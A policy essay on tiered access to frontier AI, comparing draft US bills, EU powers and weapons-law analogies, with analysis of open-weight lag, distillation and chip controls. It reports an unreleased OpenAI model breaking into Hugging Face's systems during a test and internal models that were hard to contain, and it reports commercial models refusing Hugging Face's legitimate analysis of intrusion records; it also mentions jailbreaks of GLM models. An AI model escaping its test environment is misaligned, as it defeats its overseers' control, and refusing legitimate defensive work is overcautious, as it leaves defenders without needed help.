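The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would formally establish CAISI, give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and require large developers to plan for serious risks before releasing a model, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

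This bill would license private testing organisations to monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a tester found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports the bill and argues that the government should license several testers because nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe, and the methods will need constant rebuilding. Many American states similarly license private garages to inspect cars. The usual worry is that car owners prefer lenient garages, and AI developers would have the same incentive to prefer lenient testers.

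The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but says this restriction is so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. Its prospects are also uncertain, since sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that only a rival Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance before 2027.

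In June, two days before the government's letter, Anthropic publicly called on Congress to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations and to let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz (2026)). On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, apparently the Great American AI Act. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough"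 and promised to rewrite it.

A court hearing would have protected Anthropic well in June, since the government could hardly have shown that Fable was about to cause a catastrophe. But "imminent" is a very demanding standard. It is close to the test for censoring a newspaper, and *Holder* suggests that the Constitution requires less when the government restricts help to terrorists. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus might be on sale for a year before anyone misused it, and the government could not prove on any given day that an attack was coming.

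The European Union gives its regulator more freedom. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission doesn't need a judge's permission to use these powers, but providers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

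| | Who tests the model | Who can block it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | NSA and other federal agencies | Nobody, under the order itself | Not applicable |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensed private organisations | A court, at the request of an attorney general | A tester found it too dangerous to release |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |
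| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" |

These proposals mostly concern whether a developer may sell a model at all. A tiered scheme also needs rules for who may buy which capability, and the proposals would leave Anthropic and OpenAI most of their current discretion over that. Congress could address this by adding a few access rules to any of these bills, such as published criteria for vetted users and an appeal to someone outside the company.

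### Three meanings of a private ban

A closed tier for AI raises a different problem, because "no private person may have it" can mean three things in weapons law.

A closed tier can mean that nobody may have the weapon, including the government. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and later joined a treaty that bans them for every member. This was easier because an army can defend itself against plague without owning plague bombs. A similar ban on cyber capabilities would weaken cyber defense, since defenders find and fix vulnerabilities with the same skills attackers use. A ban would also be harder to apply to AI because a developer, unlike a chemist making a nerve agent, may not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. To ensure that nobody ever held a closed-tier model, the government would have to stop training runs based on a forecast of what the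 model could do.

A ban can also mean that only the state may have the banned item. The world's two authorised stocks of smallpox virus are in government laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. The United States government has no frontier model of its own, so a state monopoly on AI would require it to build one or take one over. The monopoly would also remove an outside check on how officials use the system.

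Finally, private companies may make and hold the weapon for the state, and American law arranges this in two ways. A licensed machine gun manufacturer owns its factory and guns and can design new models at its own expense, although the 1986 freeze keeps it from selling them to private buyers. At the Pantex nuclear weapons plant near Amarillo, Texas, a contractor's employees assemble warheads, but the government owns the site, the warheads and the plutonium. The plant kept running when the government chose a new contractor in 2024.

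The government couldn't change contractors at Anthropic in this way, because the company owns the weights and employs the people who understand them. In an AI version of Pantex, the government would own the weights and computers and pay a company to run them. That might suit a model built only for military hacking, but it would be hard to apply to a general model that also writes software for millions of customers, unless the government wanted to run that commercial business as well.

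The gun maker is the closer match to an AI company, but Colt can build a fully automatic rifle for the army and a semi-automatic one for the public that lacks the parts for automatic fire. By contrast, only safeguards kept Fable 5 users from accessing Mythos 5's capabilities. A licensed AI company that also sold to the public would therefore need continuing inspection of its safeguards, whereas a gun maker needs only an approved design.

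### Ben Thompson and Dean Ball

In March, a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models raised the question of who should control the most powerful AI. Anthropic's contract limited what the Department of War could do with the models, and the company was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department moved its work to OpenAI and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Noahpinion noted that the label, read strictly, could cut Anthropic off from companies such as Nvidia and Google, and perhaps put it out of business.

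Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, sided with the government. Building on Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, he argued that if a private company had invented the atomic bomb and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every reason to destroy the company. He thought Anthropic was becoming an independent base of power run by a man nobody elected. He concluded that the company must leave decisions about military use to Congress and the president, or the government would have to destroy it or remove Amodei.

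Thompson conceded that current models don't rival the US military, so his argument depends on the forecast that future AI will. The best reply is that, if he is right, a president who controls such AI without legal limits is also dangerous, particularly when the dispute is about surveillance of the public. Winning an election gives a president only the powers that the law provides, which don't include a general right to ruin a company that refuses a contract. Thompson's concern for democratic control is a good argument for a statute but a much weaker one for what the department did.

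Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued against coercion. He agreed that private firms probably shouldn't set military policy. But two administrations had signed contracts with limits on military use, and he thought the government should cancel a bad contract and explain why. Instead, the department threatened Anthropic with a designation meant for companies, such as Huawei, that foreign adversaries control. Ball summed up the message to every other firm as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business", which he considered an attack on private property. A reader of Smith's essay added that a Democratic president could use the same power against SpaceX or Palantir.

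One problem for Ball is that cancelling a contract only works when the government can buy elsewhere. It could in March, because OpenAI was ready to take over. If a single company were years ahead of the rest, cancellation would leave the military without the technology and wouldn't reduce the company's power. Smith sided with Thompson for roughly this reason. However, that is an argument for requiring a dominant supplier to serve the government on terms set by law, as the Defense Production Act already does with some materials. The government could do that without having the power to destroy a supplier as punishment.

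Ball therefore has the stronger argument about March 2026, though Thompson may be right about a later stage. Congress could give both much of what they want by creating a licence for makers. The company would keep its property, and the state would make the final decision on who else gets the most dangerous capabilities. Ball and Thompson would probably still disagree about whether the maker could refuse a particular military use. Gun makers can decline an army contract, but they don't control how the army uses their guns.

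### Models the public never sees

A closed tier may keep a capability from the public while its developer uses it daily. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

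Anthropic is right about this, because a model can hurt people outside the company even before its release. An unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. A company could also use a private model to speed up its own research and extend its lead, which is the kind of independent power that worries Thompson.

Current rules mostly take effect at release. In May, months before the Axios report, an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) warned that the White House's focus on testing public products missed risks inside the laboratories. The order that Trump signed the following month has the same weakness, because the government's 30 days are counted back from the date when a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners. For a model that never leaves the company, that period never begins. The EU's AI Act also generally exempts research and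 testing before a model goes on the market. In June, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggested that a government willing to block a model could also prohibit hazardous work inside AI companies, such as fully automating AI development. That would require a legal tool other than export controls, which would restrict the companies' foreign staff but not their American colleagues.

Weapons law regulates makers before they sell anything. A machine gun manufacturer must register a new gun even if it never leaves the factory, and a company that keeps explosives for its own use must still follow the rules on storing them and reporting thefts. An equivalent AI licence would require a developer to declare its strongest internal models, limit which employees and automated agents can use them, and report any escape from a test environment. The duty to declare would have to begin before anyone knew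 what a model could do. Training compute is a poor measure of danger, but it would work well enough as the trigger for this duty, because the developer knows the figure in advance and a false alarm would lead to little more than paperwork and an inspection.

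## Copying, open weights and the falling cost of capability

Making a machine gun takes a factory or a skilled machinist, and legal ones have only become scarcer since the 1986 freeze. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that a person can copy without removing the original. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A company can keep a model's weights on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so copying alone doesn't defeat a restricted tier. The tier fails when another developer trains a model with similar abilities and publishes the weights. Anyone Anthropic turned away can then download that model, and nobody can recall it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that governments can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, but can do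 very little about a model once its developer has released it openly. Users can also cheaply remove its guardrails by training it a little further (fine-tuning). On this view, a restricted capability becomes free to download a year later.

Copying the file costs little, but running a model of that size takes a server with several high-end chips, which most people would have to rent. However, the price of using a given capability is falling fast. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared what pairs of models cost, at advertised prices, on hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

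### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding the date when a closed model first reached it. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of general ability, puts the average lag since January at four months.

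Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability range from four to seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI measured a lag of four months on short tasks, but almost seven on a simulated company network, where a model had to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It had measured six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag for the newer GLM-5.3 using an Epoch AI index that combines many cyber tests.

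Public tests may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public test data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can train for a published test, deliberately or by accident. Raschka's figures also leave out the stronger models that companies have not released. However, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

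The evidence for biology is older and more limited. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Leading Chinese open models did about as well, so there was hardly any lag between open and closed models on that test. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, now publishes an index of biological capabilities built with Epoch AI's method, which could supply a more current figure.

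### How much time a restricted tier buys

A restricted tier protects people if defenders repair flaws before an open model with the same ability arrives. If the open model comes L days after the restricted one and a repair takes D days, defenders have to find each flaw within the first L − D days.

For software, D includes the time to write a fix and the time to install it. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the programme that gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, writing a fix for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, according to Resilient Cyber. For installation, CyberScoop reports that Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations found a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. Adding the two gives a rough D of 57 days.

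Researchers disagree about how long Mythos Preview's head start lasted. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). If Z.ai kept to that schedule, it released the weights 143 days after the Mythos announcement. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) treats that release as the end of the head start, because GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own.

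Epoch AI's figures suggest a longer head start. A model six to seven months behind in August would match closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open models stayed six months behind the old trend, they would take about 13 months to catch up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in warning about a competitor, but an average of many tests can also obscure a model's unusual strength in the one skill attackers need.

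The table shows how many days defenders have to find a flaw under each estimate of L. The last column assumes a D of 180 days, for equipment that gets updates only twice a year.

| Time until an open model catches up (L) | Days to find a flaw if D is 57 | Days to find a flaw if D is 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag at release | 7 | None |
| 122 days, the shorter cyber estimate | 65 | None |
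| 143 days, Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 | 86 | None |
| 213 days, the longer cyber estimate | 156 | 33 |
| 395 days, if open models keep to the old trend | 338 | 215 |

A repair time of 57 days is optimistic. By Anthropic's first update on Glasswing in May, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers, so the two-week average covers only the flaws that were fixed quickly. Verizon's median probably has the same bias, because organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, by comparing the old and new versions, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update.

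The security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that defenders had much of a lead. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic had withheld the details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about Mythos, the lead L was close to zero for finding flaws. Epoch AI's benchmarks don't settle this, because they mostly measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack, but they do suggest that the restriction delayed that step.

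Using the delay to harden defences is still the most practical reply to the copying objection, and it needs no other country's agreement. Defenders would gain more from installing fixes faster than from writing them faster. If AI wrote every fix instantly, they would gain 14 days, but halving the installation time would gain them about 21. Checking and patching were already the bottleneck by May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, described defenders as working harder and still falling behind. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied Verizon with data and sells security products, but the patching figures support that description.

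The result is much worse for pathogens. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the United States authorised the first vaccine eleven months later. That is longer than every lag in the table except the last, and vaccine development can't start until someone has identified the virus. Delaying access to biological capabilities is more useful for putting in place measures that work against many pathogens, such as making DNA suppliers screen their orders.

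### Guns made from files and kits

American gun regulators faced a copying problem in May 2013, when a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol made on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and other websites had copies by the time the State Department told the group to remove them.

No federal law dealt with gun files, so the department used export controls, reasoning that posting a file where foreigners can read it amounts to exporting it. Defense Distributed sued in 2015. A federal appeals court refused to let the group post the files while the case continued, partly because they would stay online essentially forever even if the government won. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change.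 The judge noted that the group could still mail or email the files within the United States, and its founder, Cody Wilson, promptly began selling them to American customers.

Export law therefore kept the files off one website but left Americans free to share them with each other. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Such a law can deter a company or a public website, but it is hard to enforce against two people who exchange a file in private.

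Regulators had more success with home-built guns, because many builders bought a kit. Federal law generally lets people who may own guns make their own without a licence or serial number. Companies sold nearly finished frames with the remaining parts, without a background check, and customers completed the guns at home. Police sent about 1,600 unserialised guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treated some kits and unfinished frames as firearms, so sellers needed a licence and had to add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers.

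The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion described a kit that a first-time builder had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes. The Court decided only that the law could cover some kits and frames, and left open how unfinished a part must be to fall outside it. The rule doesn't cover a frame that someone prints at home from ordinary plastic. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts, which would regulate the printer instead of the design file.

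Someone with a design file for a gun still has to make the gun and find ammunition. Model weights need only a computer to run, so when an attacker uses them to break into a hospital's network, there is no later physical step for the law to control. Releasing a virus still requires a laboratory and materials, so the kit rule is a better model for biology than for cyber.

### Chips and the companies that rent them

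Chips are the closest AI equivalent to Hochul's printer. Klyman and Piliero compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, because developers need them to train leading models and because the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, checks on where chips go after sale, and limits built into the hardware. These measures are meant to make it possible to halt dangerous training altogether, but governments could also use them to keep open models further behind.

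Chip controls mainly affect training, which takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model takes far fewer, so the controls could delay the next open model but would do little to limit the use of models people already have.

The United States is already trying this. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Overseas data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.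 Unless another company published a better model, L would then grow by a day for each day of waiting, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

A limit on training compute would become less effective as training methods improve, because developers would need fewer chips to reach the same capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest having experts revise the limit regularly. But if the limit kept falling, it would eventually cover universities and ordinary businesses, much as a longer minimum barrel length would bring more hunting rifles under the National Firearms Act.

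Identity checks at cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, likewise detect large purchases more easily than small ones. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify their foreign customers. A provider would notice a stranger renting 10,000 chips for three months, just as a dynamite supplier would notice an unusually large order. It would struggle to identify a customer who rents one server and uses an open model for a cyberattack on a hospital, unless it also inspected what the customer was doing.

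The United States can restrict chip sales without China's consent, but it needs help from the few countries that supply the industry. These include Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. A global register or a worldwide cap on training would also need China's cooperation.

### Distillation

A developer can also catch up by distillation, which means sending a stronger model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026).

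How much distillation shortens the lag is unclear. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

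Access tiers make distillation harder, because a developer can hide a large number of queries more easily among millions of subscribers than among 200 vetted organisations. But Mythos Preview never had ordinary subscribers, and Z.ai still produced a model that could build complete attacks within five months. Z.ai may have distilled other American models, or simply done good research. Limits on distillation would probably delay competitors by some months but not stop them from catching up.

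American companies can impose these limits on their own by checking customers, capping use and looking for accounts that send queries in bulk. Punishing a developer in Beijing for breaking an American company's terms would take Chinese cooperation, or sanctions that work without it.

### Removing dangerous abilities before release

If open models will catch up anyway, their developers could make them safer before release. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests, according to Baptista and Chen. Z.ai also argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, a fair criticism of restricted programmes.

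In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Fine-tuning would often remove even stronger refusals.

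Removing dangerous material from the training data gives stronger protection against jailbreaks, which can't extract what a model never learned. Wei et al. (2025) consider it unclear how well this works for biological models, particularly against determined people who fine-tune them for malicious use. Fine-tuning takes suitable data and some skill, so removal is a better defence against Noah Smith's angry teenager than against a state weapons programme. It is of little use in cybersecurity, because repairing software flaws requires knowledge that also helps to exploit them.

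*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends suppressing help with evading DNA-order screening in all models, but providing tiered access to the design of DNA fragments and the control of laboratory robots. The tiered abilities would have to stay out of open-weight models, because a developer can't check the identity of someone who downloads the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that developers have little commercial reason to do this work. It protects the public only if all the leading open-weight developers do it. An American law could make Amazon remove abilities from Ergo, but people could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of Ergo.

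The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one way to judge a release, by its "marginal risk", meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Ergo might pass that test easily because Kimi is stronger. But small increases add up, and if each developer can justify a release by comparing it with the previous one, the test will eventually allow almost anything.

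Removal therefore needs China's agreement more than any of the other replies except a global limit on training. China has some reason to agree, since an attacker can use GLM-5.3 against a hospital in Shanghai as well as one in Chicago. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. Sharing a reliable method for keeping knowledge of dangerous viruses out of a model would be similar, because the United States and China would each be safer if the other used it.

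## Where the lines could fall

Two published designs sort AI into tiers. One ranks whole AI systems by how much harm they could do, and the other covers which cybersecurity defenders should get which hacking capabilities. Neither weighs the risk of open access against what ordinary users would lose without it.

### Two published designs

Toh and Jain (2026) base *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* on a principle of proportionate access. As a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to cause serious harm, fewer people should have access to it, and those who do should meet more conditions.

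| | Learning tier | Exploration tier | Frontier tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Students, teachers and the public | Researchers, developers and businesses | Vetted organisations doing high-consequence work |
| Identity | Anonymous use is acceptable | Registration, with stricter checks for stronger systems | Full identification |
| Logging | None | A record of use | Full logs, and a record of the model's origin |
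| Accountability | Minimal | Identified users and organisations | Contracts with institutions |
| Weights | Open | Open or gated | Not available to the public |

A regulator would score each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record. The highest score decides the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful system into the learning tier by marketing it as a tutor. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for an agent that can acquire resources or create more agents. An agent that works for long periods with authority to act scores 3, which pushes it towards the frontier tier even if its test scores are modest. Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to assign the tiers.

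Using the highest score makes the scheme hard to game, but it doesn't account for usefulness. Permitted access falls as capability, autonomy and potential harm rise, and only better evidence of safety can raise it. Astra's hacking ability would put it in the frontier tier even for someone who only wants it to write a poem. Toh and Jain would use dangerous-capability tests to separate the exploration and frontier tiers, but they don't set a threshold score or specify what an organisation must prove to count as vetted.

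The other design, known as differential access, dates from 2025 and covers only cybersecurity. Its goal is to give defenders better tools than attackers can get, and it offers developers three approaches:

- **Promote access** suits weak capabilities, such as spotting badly configured equipment. The developer opens them to everyone and may subsidise defenders who are slow to adopt them.
- **Manage access** suits medium-risk capabilities. A vetted researcher might have the model write an attack that proves a flaw is real, but not plan a campaign against a named target.
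- **Deny by default** suits capabilities that would give a small gang the power of a national intelligence agency. A few defenders get the model, and others get a service, such as a simulated attack on their own network.

To choose an approach, the developer rates the model's skill from 0 to 6, then considers how safely each defender could use the model and how many other people depend on that defender. A small hospital may matter a great deal but have nobody able to run such a tool, so the developer would reach it through the company that supplies its security software.

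Glasswing and the cyber tiers that followed it look much like managed access. However, the design doesn't specify the skill level at which to switch from one approach to the next, and it leaves the criteria for identity checks to later research. It also relies on the assumption that defenders can use the same skill as attackers, which is true of finding software flaws but much less true of designing a virus.

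### Weighing misuse against lost benefit

A simple model can bring in the missing benefit. For one capability and one group of users, over a year:

expected misuse = users × share with harmful intent × added chance of success × harm per success

A restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more expected misuse than it costs in lost benefit.

The added chance covers only what the AI contributes. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of a ladder that each person has already partly built. A state hacking unit already has most of the rungs, so a model adds little. A complete beginner may still fall short even with the model's help. The model matters most to people in between, who lack only the rungs it can supply.

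*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack in a similar way, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine. No single factor explained most of the increase, so a rule that controls only one factor may leave much of the risk in place. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

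That warning applies even more to the table below, which uses invented numbers for a capability that helps people attack business software.

| Illustrative figures | Open access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Share with harmful intent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Added chance of success | 1% | 5% |
| Harm per success | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected misuse per year | $200 million | $100,000 |
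| Expected misuse per user | $20 | $5 |

The added chance is higher under vetted access because approved users get fewer refusals and are probably more skilled.

Vetting prevents nearly all of the $200 million in harm, but it takes the capability away from 9.98 million people. The restriction is worthwhile if each of them would have gained less than about $20 a year from the capability, which is the expected harm from misuse per user under open access. They would lose about $50 million in total at $5 each, and about $500 million at $50 each.

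The number of users hardly matters to where the line should be drawn, because each extra user adds both harm and benefit. A cap on numbers, like the fixed stock of legal machine guns, reduces total harm but doesn't improve the ratio of benefit to harm unless it also changes who gets access.

The share of users with harmful intent is the least certain number. If it were 1 in 1,000, the break-even benefit would rise to $200, and at 1 in 100,000 it would fall to $2. The estimate for vetted users is also too optimistic if attackers can steal approved accounts, which are an obvious target. The model is therefore useful only when the estimated benefit is far above or below break-even.

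A person rule, such as a background check, mainly reduces the share of users who intend harm. An item rule that removes a skill from a model, or filters its answers, reduces how much the model raises those users' chance of success. A purpose rule does the same by limiting users to tasks that fit their approved work. AI companies have little control over how much harm a successful attack causes, but a hospital, for example, can reduce that harm by keeping backup power and paper records.

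Safeguards reduce the added risk partly by slowing attackers down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) explains how a developer could measure the delay. Testers try to get past the safeguards and record how long each success takes. The developer then compares those times with experts' estimates of how long a novice would keep trying.

The result also depends on the baseline, as it does in uplift trials. Murray and colleagues compare today's risk with the risk in a world that has little or no AI, which helps a government decide how much to spend on defences. Clymer and colleagues compare it with the risk in a world without one particular assistant. The second comparison is better for deciding whether to restrict that assistant, because a restriction can prevent only the harm the assistant adds.

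Attackers and defenders may also find substitutes at different speeds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a case where well-equipped attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, and scattered defenders need 1.43. These figures are assumed, but in such a case the restriction gives the attackers a lead of four or five months. The restriction could still be justified, because casual attackers may have no substitute at all. A regulator should therefore estimate the effect on each group separately rather than rely on one average attacker.

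### Five capabilities placed

| Capability | Nearest match in weapons law | Suggested tier | Rule that does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding help | Ammonium nitrate sold as fertiliser | Open | Item rule: filters for openly harmful requests |
| Finding software flaws | Dynamite | Open for a user's own code, otherwise licensed | Person rule: checks on identity and work |
| Building working attacks on power grids | A machine gun made after 1986 | Top of the licensed tier | Purpose rule: written permission from the grid's operator |
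| Planning work with dangerous pathogens | Anthrax and other Tier 1 select agents | Licensed, for registered institutions only | Person rule, backed by a check on the project |
| Autonomous AI research | A machine gun factory | A licence for the developer, with no customer tier | Rules on declaring, containing and inspecting systems |

**Everyday coding help** is the easiest case. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites three field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers, in which access to a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. For a professional, that could easily be worth thousands of dollars a year, far more than the $20 in the example. The best argument for a higher tier is that an intruder can assemble an attack from innocent-looking answers, and an agent that works alone for hours can do this for them. But vetting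 every programmer would be very expensive, and the intruder could switch to a downloaded model. If open access proved too loose, the next step should be mass registration, like that for a driving licence.

**Finding software flaws** is closer to dynamite, which is dangerous but useful to many ordinary businesses. Mosk compared large American firms that got early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that couldn't get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 percent.

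The share fell mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws, while the number exploited didn't change. Mosk's result is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. It also compares firms that had access to the model with firms that didn't, so it can't show what would have happened if everyone had got access.

The best argument for a lower tier is that a small circle of approved firms leaves most defenders out. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model makes the defensive benefit narrow and dependent on the vendor's choices, and favours verified access for many more defenders. Letting anyone scan code they control would meet much of this objection, but it wouldn't help independent researchers, who look for flaws in other people's products. Those who had worked only on the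 Glasswing firms' code stayed in business after the launch by looking for flaws in code the model hadn't searched. They reported 57 percent fewer flaws in the Glasswing firms' code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

**Attacks on power grids** have few legitimate users, but their work matters. A grid tester could need a letter from the grid's operator, much as a gun dealer needs one from a police department to hold a new machine gun. The strongest case for a stricter tier is that some grid equipment gets updates only twice a year, so a leaked attack could work for months and harm people who never agreed to the test. A regulator persuaded by this could deny direct access altogether and have the developer test the operator's network as a service.

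Such a service might be too slow in an emergency. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intrusion. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, according to Commey, and the company finished the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Commey recommends that operators of critical infrastructure arrange emergency access in advance, either through a provider that can identify them or with a model they run themselves. A grid operator should have that arrangement whichever tier lawmakers choose.

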